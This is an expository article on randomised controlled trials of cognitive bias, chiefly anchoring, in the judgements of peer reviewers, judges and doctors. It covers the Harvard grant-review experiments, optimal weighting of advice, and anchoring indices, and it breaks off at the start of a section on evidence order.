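# Randomised controlled trials of cognitive bias in professional judgement

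## What a randomised test of bias is and why it is needed

In a randomised controlled trial of cognitive bias, researchers randomly assign the information people see before making a judgement, then compare their judgements. The participants are journal reviewers, courtroom judges, doctors, examiners and members of grant panels, who judge others as part of their work. Their decisions determine who goes to prison, who gets a scan and whose laboratory stays open, so it matters if something that should carry little or no weight can influence them. Below, "the evaluator" is the person whose judgement is being tested, and "the case" is what they judge, whether a manuscript or a patient.

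### Bias and anchoring

A cognitive bias is a tendency to make errors of judgement in the same direction because of how people think rather than what they want. Doctors are biased if they generally favour whichever diagnosis they heard first more than it warrants, whereas two doctors who disagree haphazardly about the same scan are merely inconsistent. Identifying a bias requires a benchmark, which is the response an unbiased evaluator would give. Since earlier information often deserves some weight, an unbiased evaluator may also respond to it.

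Much of the research on such errors goes back to Tversky and Kahneman (1974), two psychologists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, they argued that people handle hard questions with a few mental shortcuts, which are usually useful but sometimes lead to severe, predictable mistakes. One shortcut is to start from an available value and adjust it. People usually adjust too little, so their final answers stay too close to the starting value. Tversky and Kahneman called this effect anchoring. It occurs when a value considered earlier, the anchor, pulls a later judgement towards it more than that value justifies.

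In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They then asked about a percentage, such as the share of United Nations members that are African. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the wheel's number, then moved up or down from that number to reach their estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65, so the arbitrary starting number shifted the median by 20 points. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

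The spin of a wheel has no connection with the membership of the United Nations, so two similar groups should have given similar answers whatever number came up. The difference between their answers shows an error even if the real percentage is unknown. This makes the method useful for studying professional judgement, where there is usually no known right prison term or right score for a grant proposal to compare against.

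An anchor can also come from a person's own thinking. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. In that time, students can only multiply the first few numbers and extrapolate, and those numbers are larger in the descending version. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one, while the correct answer is 40,320. By the same logic, a doctor's first impression could serve as an anchor for the final diagnosis. Tversky and Kahneman said that experienced researchers are prone to the same biases when they think intuitively, but their example was the neglect of prior probabilities, so anchoring among professionals still needed to be tested.

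### How a randomised trial works

Suppose a research funder wants to know whether reviewers lean towards an earlier panel's score for a proposal. It sends four reviewers the same proposal and the same form. The only difference is on the cover sheet, where two reviewers read that the earlier panel gave the proposal 9 out of 10 and two read that it gave 3. Staff draw names from a hat to decide who gets which sheet.

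The table lists what each reviewer would do in each situation. No real funder could fill it in, because a reviewer who has already assessed a proposal in one situation cannot assess it afresh in the other.

| Reviewer | Score after seeing a 3 | Score after seeing a 9 | Effect on this reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| D | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| Average | 5.5 | 7.0 | +1.5 |

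The trial is meant to estimate the average effect, which is 1.5 points. Suppose the hat assigns the 9 to A and C. They give scores of 6 and 9, which average 7.5. B and D see the 3 and give scores of 5 and 7, which average 6. The funder subtracts 6 from 7.5 and gets 1.5, the correct average effect.

The draw could have been less lucky. There are six ways to split four reviewers into two pairs, one for each cover sheet, and four of them give an estimate of 1.5. If C and D both see the 9, the estimate is 4.0. If A and B both see it, the estimate is −1.0, which has the wrong sign. But the six estimates average exactly 1.5, because when every split is equally likely, the difference between the group averages is right on average over all possible draws. (Statisticians call such an estimate "unbiased", which has nothing to do with the reviewers' psychology.) The philosophical article *Rigour versus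 the need for evidential diversity* calls it "astounding" that a randomised trial can estimate the average of individual effects that no method can ever observe.

Reviewers C and D are generous whichever sheet they receive. Had the reviewers chosen their own sheets, or had the staff sent the 9s to senior people, the 9s might have gone to generous reviewers every time, and the funder would have mistaken their generosity for an effect of the number. A draw from a hat does not depend on generosity, experience, mood or traits that nobody has thought to measure, so any such trait can line up with the cover sheet only by chance. Chance matters less as the groups grow, and with 400 reviewers a split as lopsided as the worst one above would be extraordinarily rare. Researchers express the remaining uncertainty from chance as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repetitions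 of the trial, 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect.

Random assignment addresses only differences that existed before the draw. If the sheets with a 9 also carry the letterhead of a more prestigious panel, the funder cannot tell whether the number or the letterhead changed the scores. If the reviewers who saw a 3 lose interest and drop out more often, the remaining reviewers in the two groups are no longer comparable. Either problem would be a confounder, something other than the intended cause that could produce the observed difference. The draw also does not make these four reviewers typical of reviewers elsewhere, and the average does not show that B ignored the number while C moved by three points.

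### Why records of past decisions are not enough

Hospitals, courts and journals already hold records of a great many decisions, and looking for bias in them is cheaper than running an experiment. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) made a careful attempt in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, which they describe as the first study of anchoring in large-scale, detailed clinical data. Their study illustrates both the uses and the limits of such records.

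Ly and colleagues studied emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. When a patient arrives there, a triage nurse types a short "patient visit reason" before any doctor sees the patient. The study covered patients with diagnosed heart failure who came in short of breath. For some, the nurse had written only something like "shortness of breath", while for others the note also mentioned heart failure. Breathlessness in such a patient may well come from the failing heart, but it can also come from a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs that doctors find only if they test for it. Ly and colleagues asked whether doctors who had read "heart failure" would test for clots less often.

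The data covered 108,019 visits to 104 facilities between 2011 and 2018. The note mentioned heart failure in 4,392 of them, or 4.1%. Ly and colleagues used regression to adjust for the patients' age, sex, race, medical history and some vital signs, and for the time of the visit, and in effect compared patients of the same doctor. After adjustment, doctors tested for clots in 8.8% of visits where the note mentioned heart failure and in 13.4% of the others. The difference is 4.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 5.7), or about a third fewer tests. When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors who did test for clots did so 15.5 minutes later on average. Doctors also more often ordered blood tests used to check for worsening heart failure in these visits (78.0% against 71.1%).

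Fewer tests would be fine if these patients had fewer clots. To check, Ly and colleagues counted the clots found within 30 days, assuming that a missed clot would keep causing trouble until someone found it. The rates were similar, at 1.2% with the mention of heart failure and 1.1% without it. During the emergency visit itself, though, doctors diagnosed clots in 0.08% of patients with the mention and 0.23% of those without it. Ly and colleagues interpreted this to mean that clots were about equally common in both groups, but doctors who had seen the words "heart failure" took longer to find them.

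That may be correct. The difficulty is that no one drew the notes from a hat. Nurses wrote "heart failure" about particular patients for particular reasons, and the two groups differed before any doctor read a word:

| Patients with... | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above 100 | 13.7% | 21.2% |
| Oxygen saturation below 90% | 7.1% | 12.7% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 51.7% | 69.1% |
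| Recent cancer | 12.8% | 16.0% |
| An earlier clot in the lungs or deep veins | 11.1% | 12.6% |
| Three or more admissions for heart failure in the past year | 10.3% | 4.9% |

Patients whose triage note mentioned heart failure were less likely to have a racing heart, recent cancer or an earlier clot, all standard reasons to suspect a new clot. They had also been in hospital for heart failure more often. Doctors might therefore have tested them less for clots even without seeing the note.

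Ly and colleagues adjusted for everything in the table, and the gap in testing shrank only from 5.2 to 4.6 points. They also repeated the analysis on a smaller, matched sample in which the two groups were more alike, and got similar but less precise results. But they could not adjust for what the records left out, and they list serious omissions. The data did not include whether a patient was coughing up blood, had swelling in both legs, or was known to the nurse from repeated earlier flare-ups. And a man who tells the nurse that his heart is playing up again will probably tell the doctor too, so the doctor may be responding to him rather than to the note.

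The 30-day figures are weaker evidence against these objections than they first appear. Only 43 patients in the heart-failure group were found to have a clot. The difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher. Against a base rate of 1.1%, that allows for a risk about a fifth lower or about a third higher.

An experiment would deal with both the leg swelling and the talkative patient. Researchers would take patients who all have heart failure and let chance decide whether the doctor's screen reads "shortness of breath" or "shortness of breath, heart failure". Swollen legs would then be about equally common under both labels. Two critics, Aberegg and Graham, pointed out that earlier work on anchoring had dealt with numbers and not with diagnoses. Ly and Song (2023) accepted this in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*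 and agreed that controlled experiments would be useful. They defended their study on the grounds that no such experiments existed yet and that it was among the first to offer any evidence from a clinic, which seems a fair description of its value.

### What fifty years of anchoring experiments leave open

There are, by contrast, many experiments on numerical anchors. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, published in *Management Science*, Schley and Weingarten (2026) pooled 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers within the groups, with a small correction for small samples. If reviewers' scores for a proposal typically have a standard deviation of 10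 points, a g of 0.825 means that the average score is about 8 points higher with the high anchor than with the low one. If the scores are also normally distributed, roughly 80% of the reviewers who saw the high anchor would score above the average of those who saw the low one. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more easily than dull ones, but the effect stayed large after they corrected for it.

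Anchoring is real, and its effect is large in a typical experiment, but a judge or a grant reviewer will not necessarily show an effect of 0.825. The narrow confidence interval describes the average over all the experiments, whose results vary widely. Schley and Weingarten report an I² statistic of 93.73%, which means that nearly all of this variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. They found smaller effects, or none, when the anchor was a random number, when people saw a number but did not have to compare anything with it, and when participants had an incentive to be accurate.

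The last of these is hard to reconcile with the wheel of fortune experiment, where payment made no difference. It also rests on a comparison between studies, and researchers who pay for accuracy may differ from those who don't in the questions they ask, the anchors they choose and the people they recruit. The emergency-room comparison had the same problem, with patients instead of experiments. An earlier version of the article, *50 Years of Anchoring*, therefore added an experiment with 1,968 participants to test such factors directly, and incentives did not reliably change the effect. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which presents the experiment separately, reports that incentives had little or no influence. By contrast, *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports the result stated in its title. The two results may be compatible,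 since earning a bonus for a good guess differs from having to live with the decision, though neither resembles sentencing a defendant.

The new experiment also found factors that would weaken anchoring in professionals and others that would strengthen it. Participants who felt they knew more about a topic showed less anchoring, which is encouraging for specialists. Mental load, which is high for an emergency doctor on a busy shift, made anchoring stronger. Anchors that were less informative about the right answer had weaker effects, but the anchors that professionals meet, such as a colleague's score or a triage nurse's note, tend to be quite informative. Some of the movement towards an informative anchor is reasonable, and a g calculated from the raw difference between two groups counts it along with the error.

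## Deciding what response would count as bias

A reviewer gives a grant proposal 5 points out of 8, learns that two colleagues gave it 3, and lowers her score to 4. She may have simply gone along with their scores, or she may have sensibly concluded that they noticed something she missed. In Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’* (2019), Misha Teplitskiy, who helped run a trial of almost exactly this situation, said that it is "generally good to take other opinions into account", above all those of serious experts. So researchers cannot call a change in scores a bias until they compare it with a benchmark for how much reviewers should change their scores, and only the difference counts as error.

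### How far an unbiased reviewer would move

Suppose that each proposal has some true merit and that each score equals this merit plus an error. The errors average zero, so nobody is generally harsh or generous, but some reviewers make bigger errors than others. Let s² be the variance of the reviewer's own errors, meaning their average squared size, and let t² be the variance of the errors in the advice she receives. If she puts a weight of w on the advice and 1 − w on her own score, and the two errors are independent, the error variance of her combined score is

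(1 − w)²s² + w²t²

and this is smallest when

w = s² / (s² + t²).

The more reliable advice is relative to an expert's own score, the more weight she should give it. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues derive a more general version of this rule in *Social Influence among Experts* as a standard for their trial.

In the example, the reviewer gave a 5 and her two colleagues each gave a 3. If all three are equally reliable and err independently, the average of the colleagues' scores has half the error variance of a single score. So t² = s²/2, w = 2/3, and the best combined score is 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 3 = 3.67, which is the plain average of the three scores. A fall of 1.33 points would therefore not be bias, and the reviewer who dropped only to 4 moved, if anything, too little.

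The benchmark changes with what she knows about the source of the number:

| What she learns after giving a 5 | Weight it deserves | Best combined score |
|---|---|---|
| One equally reliable colleague gave a 3 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Two equally reliable colleagues gave a 3, with independent errors | 0.67 | 3.67 |
| Two equally reliable colleagues gave a 3, but their errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.57 | 3.86 |
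| One colleague with twice her error variance gave a 3 | 0.33 | 4.33 |
| A wheel of fortune stopped at 3 | 0 | 5.00 |

The third row applies when the colleagues tend to miss the same flaws, for example because they trained in the same laboratory. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewer's own errors may also be correlated with those in the advice. If c is the covariance between them, which measures how far the two errors rise and fall together, the best weight becomes (s² − c) / (s² + t² − 2c). If a colleague copied her score and added some noise, c would equal s² and the best weight would be zero.

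Professionals seem to find this overlap hard to handle. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) studied radiologists who received AI predictions about patients, such as the probability of pneumonia. According to the summary in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored the statistical dependence between the predictions and their own information. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance.

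In a real trial nobody knows the variances s² and t², but sometimes this matters little. When the advice comes from anonymous colleagues in the same pool, the reviewer has no reason to think her own score is better than theirs, so she should give every score equal weight. If k independent colleagues agree on a score, its weight should be k/(k + 1), whatever the variances are.

The assumption of a single true merit is harder to avoid. One reviewer may be scoring the statistics and another the clinical promise, in which case their scores measure different things. The purpose of the score also matters. A funder that plans to average the scores itself may want each reviewer's independent opinion, and then a reviewer who ignores her colleagues is doing her job. Some evidence supports averaging reviewers' independent scores. Boudreau's review of experiments on peer review, in *Field Experiments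 in the Science of Science* (2026), describes a study by Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) in which two panels assessed the same 65 Finnish grant proposals. The panels' scores after discussion differed by two points or more, on a six-point scale, for 26% of the proposals. The averages of their scores from before the discussion differed that much for only 14%.

When people want the most accurate answer, they usually move less than the rule recommends. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 346 effect sizes from 53 articles and found that people adjusted their estimates 39% of the way towards the advice on average. If the two estimates were equally good, 50% would be right. Correcting for publication bias suggested that the true figure is lower than 39%. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, 46 participants responded to how good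 their adviser was, but their average weight on the advice was 0.16 below the optimum. They mostly trusted themselves more even when the adviser was more accurate.

An evaluator who moves too far towards her colleagues' score has been anchored by it, while one who moves too little may be anchored by her own first score. Without a benchmark for how far she should move, a drop from 5 to 4 could be either too large or too small.

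### The anchoring index and the uncorrected share

In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Jacowitz and Kahneman set out a method for measuring how strongly an anchor affects estimates. They first had a calibration group estimate uncertain quantities without anchors. They then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as anchors for other participants, who judged whether the true value was higher or lower before making their own estimates. This makes it possible to compare anchoring across different questions, such as the length of a river and the number of members of a parliament, because the anchors are at the same percentiles of the unanchored estimates.

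The usual summary of such an experiment is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median of high-anchor group − median of low-anchor group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the medians were as far apart as the anchors. For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. Some researchers ignore the sign, as in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), which takes the absolute value of the ratio. This is risky because a group that moved away from the anchor would get the same index as a group that moved towards it.

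Under the updating rule, each answer is a weighted average of the person's own opinion and the anchor. If everyone puts weight w on the anchor, the two groups' medians will differ by w times the distance between the anchors. The index then equals w, and researchers can compare it directly with the weight people should have given the anchor. They should have given the wheel's number no weight, so the whole 0.36 was error.

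The four reviewers at the imaginary funder in the previous section would have had a median score of 7 after seeing a 9 from the earlier panel and 5.5 after seeing a 3. The index is 1.5/6, or 0.25. If the earlier panel had picked its scores at random, 0.25 would measure the reviewers' bias. If the panel was as reliable as each reviewer, the reviewers should have given its score a weight of 0.5, and an index of 0.25 would mean they had given it too little weight.

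A different measure is useful when the suspected anchor is the evaluator's own first judgement. Suppose that some reviewers assess a paper containing an error, learn of the correction and revise their scores, while a control group sees only the corrected paper. The control group's average is the benchmark, because it shows what similar reviewers think of the same paper without a mistaken first impression. The uncorrected share is the part of the initial mistake that survives the revision:

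uncorrected share = (control − revised) / (control − initial)

The measure is 0 if the reviewers' revised scores fully catch up with the control group's, 1 if the reviewers do not change their scores, and negative if the revised scores overshoot the control group's.

Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, ran a trial of this sort with a figure that at first made the paper's results look weak. The share is easy to work out from their averages:

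| Score | Control | Initial | Revised | Uncorrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 6.037 | 5.519 | 5.907 | 0.25 |
| Evaluation of evidence (1–4) | 2.352 | 1.908 | 2.389 | −0.08 |

A quarter of the error seems to remain uncorrected in the overall score and none in the score for the evidence. But the faulty figure had lowered the overall score by only about half a point, so small changes in the control group's average would change the uncorrected share a lot. If that average had been a quarter of a point higher, the share would have been about 0.5, and if it had been 0.13 points lower, the share would have been zero. Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the revised and control scores on either measure. The uncorrected share is best read alongside the differences used to calculate it, and it is meaningless if the error barely affected the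 initial scores.

### Two grant competitions at Harvard

The largest trials of how grant reviewers respond to each other's scores took place at Harvard Medical School. *Conservatism Gets Funded* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two field experiments in real competitions, which awarded more than $250,000 in total. The experiments involved 369 evaluators and 97 projects. Many evaluators reviewed several projects, so there were 761 reviews.

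The 2017 competition invited proposals of up to three pages for using computation to solve problems in human health. It drew 47 proposals and awarded prizes of $500 or $1,000 to twelve of them. The 277 reviewers came from seven US medical schools, and most assessed only one proposal. The 2018 competition, about the microbes that live in the human body, offered five larger awards of up to $50,000 each. Its 92 reviewers assessed 50 proposals, usually several each, which let the researchers compare how the same person reacted to different information.

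In both competitions the reviewers worked online and anonymously. Each scored a proposal's overall merit, from 1 to 8 in 2017 and from 1 to 9 in 2018, with higher scores better. The next screen showed this score beside a range, such as "2–5", which supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had made the range up. The reviewer could then change her score or keep it.

The competitions differed in how the researchers chose the range. In 2017 the range was always above or below the reviewer's own score, with its midpoint 2.75 points away on average. The researchers randomised the direction for reviewers who had given a 3, 4, 5 or 6. In 2018 they randomly picked one of three fixed ranges, 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, regardless of the reviewer's score, so some ranges included that score. Lane and colleagues call these ranges neutral.

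A small control group saw only their own scores again, with the same chance to change them. This guarded against a demand effect, since people may revise a score merely because a form invites them to. None of the 38 reviews in the control group changed.

The made-up ranges, however, had a clear effect. The average change in score was 0.75 points lower among reviewers who saw a lower range than among those who saw a neutral one, and 0.43 points higher among those who saw a higher range. These estimates adjust for the original score and some characteristics of the reviewer.

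Accounts of the trials give very different figures for how many reviewers changed their scores. Teplitskiy and colleagues report that in the 2017 competition, reviewers who saw a range changed their score in 47.1% of reviews, usually by one point. Boudreau reports "nearly universal convergence", with reviewers updating in the direction of the range in 99.7% of cases across both competitions. Boudreau also notes that only 2 of 761 cases moved the opposite way. The other 759 are 99.7% of the total, so the figure probably counts every reviewer who did not move away from the range, including those who made no change and the control group, who never saw a range. Reviewers who changed their scores nearly always moved towards the range, but more than half of those shown a range in 2017 made no change.

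By a rough calculation, the reviewers in 2017 moved their scores much less than the benchmark. About 47% of reviews changed, mostly by one point, so the average movement over all the reviews was around half a point. The midpoint of the range was 2.75 points away, so the reviewers gave it a weight of somewhat less than 0.2. Even a single equally reliable colleague would have deserved 0.5, and the range appeared to come from several people. The use of whole-number scores explains little of the shortfall, since the benchmark movement is well over a point. Teplitskiy and colleagues also conclude that the reviewers gave the outside scores too little weight, as novices do in laboratory studies.

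Boudreau describes the same behaviour as scores shifting in response to "content-free reference points", with no new information about the proposals. The ranges were content-free, since the researchers had invented them, but the reviewers did not know this. People who watch a wheel of fortune spin can see that its number is worthless, whereas the Harvard reviewers believed they were looking at the opinions of fellow experts. The right benchmark is what a sensible person would do with that belief, and a sensible person would give the numbers some weight. Inventing the numbers let the researchers randomise their direction among reviewers who had given the same middling score, so a systematic difference between those reviewers must be an effect of the numbers.

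Researchers can also look for error without knowing the right weight, by finding two groups that should have moved equally and did not. In the 2017 competition, women changed their scores about 14 percentage points more often than men. Yet their initial scores were about as close to the other reviewers' average as men's were, and they were about as confident in them. Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education that such differences between equally expert people worried him. They suggest that at least one group was responding wrongly, though not necessarily the group that moved more. If reviewers in general moved too little, the women were closer to the benchmark. Because sex was not randomly assigned, the difference could also stem from something the researchers did not measure.

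### Does criticism pull harder than praise?

Lane and colleagues tested for a different asymmetry. Under the updating rule, a low score from other reviewers deserves the same weight as an equally distant high score from the same reviewers. But psychologists have often found that people give negative information more weight than positive information, a tendency known as negativity bias. Lane and colleagues predicted this bias in grant review, and the difference between −0.75 and +0.43 looks like it. They argue that it makes panels conservative, because if criticism sways other reviewers more than praise does, sharing scores will favour proposals with few weaknesses over bold ones with great strengths and visible flaws.

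Because the scale has ends, reviewers in 2017 who gave a 7 or 8 could see only a lower range, and those who gave a 1 or 2 could see only a higher one. The fixed ranges used in 2018 created a similar imbalance, since none lay above a 7. The comparison between lower and higher ranges is therefore partly a comparison between enthusiastic and scathing reviewers, a difference that was not randomised.

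Teplitskiy and colleagues found that in 2017 reviewers revised very high scores 64% of the time and very low scores only 24% of the time. For middle scores, the direction of the range was random, and reviewers revised at nearly the same rate for both directions (50.0% and 47.9%). Reviewers may have a good reason to revise very low scores less often. A reviewer who gives a proposal a 1 may have found a fatal flaw, which is still there even if other people liked the proposal.

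Lane and colleagues were aware of the problem and repeated their analysis on 430 reviews with middle scores, 3 to 6 in the 2017 competition and 4 to 6 in the 2018 one. Boudreau, who describes the subset simply as scores of 4 to 6, points out that the asymmetry nearly disappears there. The average changes are −0.62 and +0.56. By Boudreau's estimate the gap between the two effects shrinks from 0.32 points, with a standard error of 0.08, to 0.06, with a standard error of 0.10. (The standard error measures the uncertainty from chance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way.)

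This is a serious blow to the headline result, but the comparison is not quite like for like. The 0.32 comes from an analysis that adjusts for the reviewers' original scores and the 0.06 from one that does not. Lane and colleagues report both versions for both samples, along with a third that compares each reviewer with herself:

| Sample and adjustment | Lower range | Higher range | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
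| All scores, no adjustment | −0.76 | +0.45 | 0.31 |
| All scores, adjusted for original score and reviewer characteristics | −0.75 | +0.43 | 0.32 |
| All scores, also comparing each reviewer with herself | −0.87 | +0.53 | 0.34 |
| Middle scores, no adjustment | −0.62 | +0.56 | 0.06 |
| Middle scores, adjusted for original score and reviewer characteristics | −0.66 | +0.50 | 0.16 |
| Middle scores, also comparing each reviewer with herself | −0.91 | +0.51 | 0.40 |

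With the same adjustment in both samples, the asymmetry halves from 0.32 to 0.16 instead of vanishing. Boudreau's method gives a standard error of about 0.11 for the 0.16, and about 0.22 for the 0.40 in the last row, which is based on only 305 reviews. Both standard errors are probably too small, because the method treats the effects of lower and higher ranges as independent estimates, when both are differences from the same group of reviewers who saw neutral ranges. The middle scores are therefore compatible with no asymmetry and also with one as large as Lane and colleagues first reported. The trials were too small to distinguish between these possibilities once the ends of the scale are excluded.

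Lane and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on the size of the changes. In 2018 they asked reviewers to explain why they had or had not changed their scores, and sorted 286 of the explanations by topic. When the range of other reviewers' scores was lower than the reviewer's own, 84.6% of the comments dealt with the merits of the proposal, such as its design or likely impact. The share was 73.9% for higher ranges and 61.7% for neutral ones, where more reviewers just said that they stood by their judgement or agreed with the others. Comments about the merits averaged 32 words, compared with 13 for the rest. Lane and colleagues infer that reviewers who saw lower scores went back to look for weaknesses they had overlooked.

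Boudreau notes that the reviewers may have decided to follow the others first and looked for reasons afterwards. The form asked for the explanation on the same page as the new score, so readers cannot tell from the wording of the explanation whether the decision or the reasons came first.

If Lane and colleagues are right that seeing low scores makes reviewers look for weaknesses, lowering a score in response is not necessarily a bias. One reviewer gave a proposal a 5, saw a made-up range of 1–3 and lowered the score to 3, explaining that the applicants had not said how they would control for a major influence on gut bacteria. If that criticism was sound, the range had prompted a closer look and the second score was better than the first. A bias would require something more, such as reviewers looking for weaknesses after seeing low scores but never looking for strengths after seeing high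 ones. The comments are some evidence of this, since even those about a proposal's impact were mostly critical whichever range the reviewer had seen.

A firmly established asymmetry might not be an error either. The updating rule treats high and low scores alike only if they are equally reliable. Lane and colleagues cite evidence that scientists give lower scores to proposals in areas they know better, and suggest that reviewers may take a low score as a sign of expertise or diligence. If reviewers who believe this are right, low scores have a smaller t² and deserve more weight, so what looks like negativity bias would be correct updating.

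The consequences for applicants could be large in any case. Lane and colleagues examined 160 reviews in which the invented range happened to contain the true average of the other reviewers' scores, so the reviewer had seen roughly accurate information. Reviewers lowered their scores in 40 of these, raised them in 14 and left 106 unchanged. When Lane and colleagues ranked the proposals in this subset by the revised scores instead of the original ones, four of the top ten in 2017 and two of the top five in 2018 lost their places. The reviewers' scores also moved closer together, which could happen whether they were sensibly pooling their knowledge or conforming to the group.

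The random assignment leaves little doubt that experts respond to other people's scores, even anonymous ones given without any argument. But neither competition had an independent measure of a proposal's quality, so nobody can say whether the proposals that moved up were better or worse than the ones they displaced. Boudreau argues that researchers would need either such a measure or a model of how reviewers ought to update to call this response a bias. The simplest model implies that reviewers moved too little, which is close to the opposite of the conformity that the trials seem at first to show. Researchers can avoid choosing a model by using information known to deserve no weight, such as an openly arbitrary number or a planted error that they later correct.

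## Choosing which information to randomise

The Harvard reviewers saw scores that deserved some weight, but nobody could say exactly how much. Researchers have tried other treatments that make the unbiased response easier to work out: meaningless numbers, the same evidence in a different order, the same work with one feature changed, and advice the researchers know to be wrong. All of these make the evaluator's task less like the real one, though to different degrees.

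### Arbitrary numbers

If a number has no bearing on the case, any effect it has on the judgement is an error. However, it is hard to show professionals such a number without making the exercise look silly. A judge who watches someone spin a wheel of fortune will realise that the exercise has a hidden purpose.

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026), in *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging*, hid the anchor in a street address. They tested 563 judges from many jurisdictions and found that even this "patently absurd anchor" influenced their judgement. Their post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *The Bizarre Effects of Anchoring*, describes the experiment and gives results for 526 judges. The judges read about a bar that had broken a noise ordinance by putting a band on its outside deck late in the evening. They had to choose a fine that would deter the owners and reflect the disturbance to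 the neighbours. For half the judges, the bar was called Roadhouse 58, after its address, and for the other half it was called Roadhouse 11,866.

The median fine was $1,000 for Roadhouse 58 and $1,683 for Roadhouse 11,866. The p-value was 0.04, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if the address had no effect. That is fairly weak evidence by itself, though it agrees with the same researchers' results for other anchors. With only two groups, it is also impossible to tell whether the large number raised the fines or the small one lowered them.

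The anchoring index for this experiment is 683/11,808, or about 0.06, compared with 0.36 for the wheel of fortune. The index is small because the anchors were very far apart, but the fine still rose by two thirds. The index can therefore make the effect of an extreme anchor look trivial.

Seven judges fined Roadhouse 11,866 exactly $11,866. Perhaps they mistook the number for something in the ordinance, which would not be anchoring in the usual sense. But they were under 3% of the judges who saw that name, probably too few to move the median far.

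Rachlinski and Wistrich have also used numbers that judges encounter at work. In one experiment, some federal judges first ruled on a frivolous motion claiming that a lawsuit fell short of the $75,000 minimum for federal court. They then awarded 29% less for a serious injury than judges who had not dealt with the motion. In another, offers from settlement talks influenced the judges' awards, even though the researchers reminded them that such talks are inadmissible. A settlement offer may well indicate what a claim is worth, so a judge who uses it is not necessarily reasoning badly. It should have no effect on the award only because the law forbids using it. An inadmissible offer is a more realistic treatment than a street address, but it tests whether judges can obey a rule rather than whether they can recognise a useless number.

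Scientists rating papers have given less consistent results. Bornmann, Ganser and Tekles (2023), in *Anchoring effects in the assessment of papers*, emailed 77,872 authors and asked each to rate a paper they had cited, on a scale from 1 to 100. Only 1,153 completed the survey. One group had to type in a random access code between 1 and 99, a second saw how the paper ranked for citations, a third saw how its journal ranked, and a control group saw no number. The average rating was 75.3 among people with low codes and 76.0 among those with high codes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Papers with lower citation ranks averaged 75.3 and those with higher ranks 79.0, a statistically significant difference.

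Scientists appeared to ignore the meaningless codes, which were random. They also appeared to rely on the citation ranks, but these were true, and highly cited papers may simply be better. More than 95% of the papers had a single rater, so the researchers could not compare ratings of the same paper with and without its citation rank. Citations and ratings were less closely related in the control group, where the relationship was not statistically significant. This is suggestive, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the groups differ.

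Bornmann and Ganser (2025), in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, acknowledge that their first survey could not show that citation ranks caused the higher ratings. They ran a second survey with 12,041 respondents and 4,704 highly cited papers, more than half of which had several raters. To make respondents think about the number on the screen, which was either a code or a citation count, they asked them before each rating whether the paper's quality was higher or lower than that number. Tversky and Kahneman's participants had similarly compared their answer with the number on a wheel.

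This time the random codes affected the ratings. Each additional ten points on the code raised the rating by about one point, or by 0.7 points among people whose invitation had warned them that the code would serve as an anchor. The difference between these estimates could be due to chance, so the warning may have had no effect. Bornmann and Ganser call the effect of the code small, but someone with a code of 90 would rate a paper nearly 8 points higher than someone with a code of 10. That is almost half a standard deviation, and the code should not have affected the rating at all. Respondents who knew the paper well were no less susceptible.

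Citation counts had no statistically significant effect when Bornmann and Ganser compared people who had rated the same paper, but seemed to matter again when the researchers ignored which paper each person had rated. This suggests that at least part of the effect in the first survey came from the quality of the papers. The second survey does not rule out a real effect, however. Among people who had received no warning, the estimate was about 0.35 points per ten citations, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.1 to 0.8. Even a clear effect would not by itself have been a bias, because citation counts are some evidence of quality.

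The comparison question is the most likely reason why the codes had an effect only in the second survey, although the surveys also used different papers. Pooled anchoring experiments show the same pattern, with weaker effects when people merely see a number. If the comparison question is the reason, the result is less realistic, because editors don't ask reviewers whether a paper is better or worse than a number such as 47. The code and the rating also used nearly the same scale, so the code might have changed how people used the scale without changing what they thought of the paper. Bornmann and Ganser do not rule this out. This problem is less likely with the street address, because it was not in dollars and the judges did not have to compare it with anything.

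### The same evidence in a different order

If a judge considers two pieces of evidence, A and B, probability theory requires that

P(guilty | A, B) = P(guilty | B, A).

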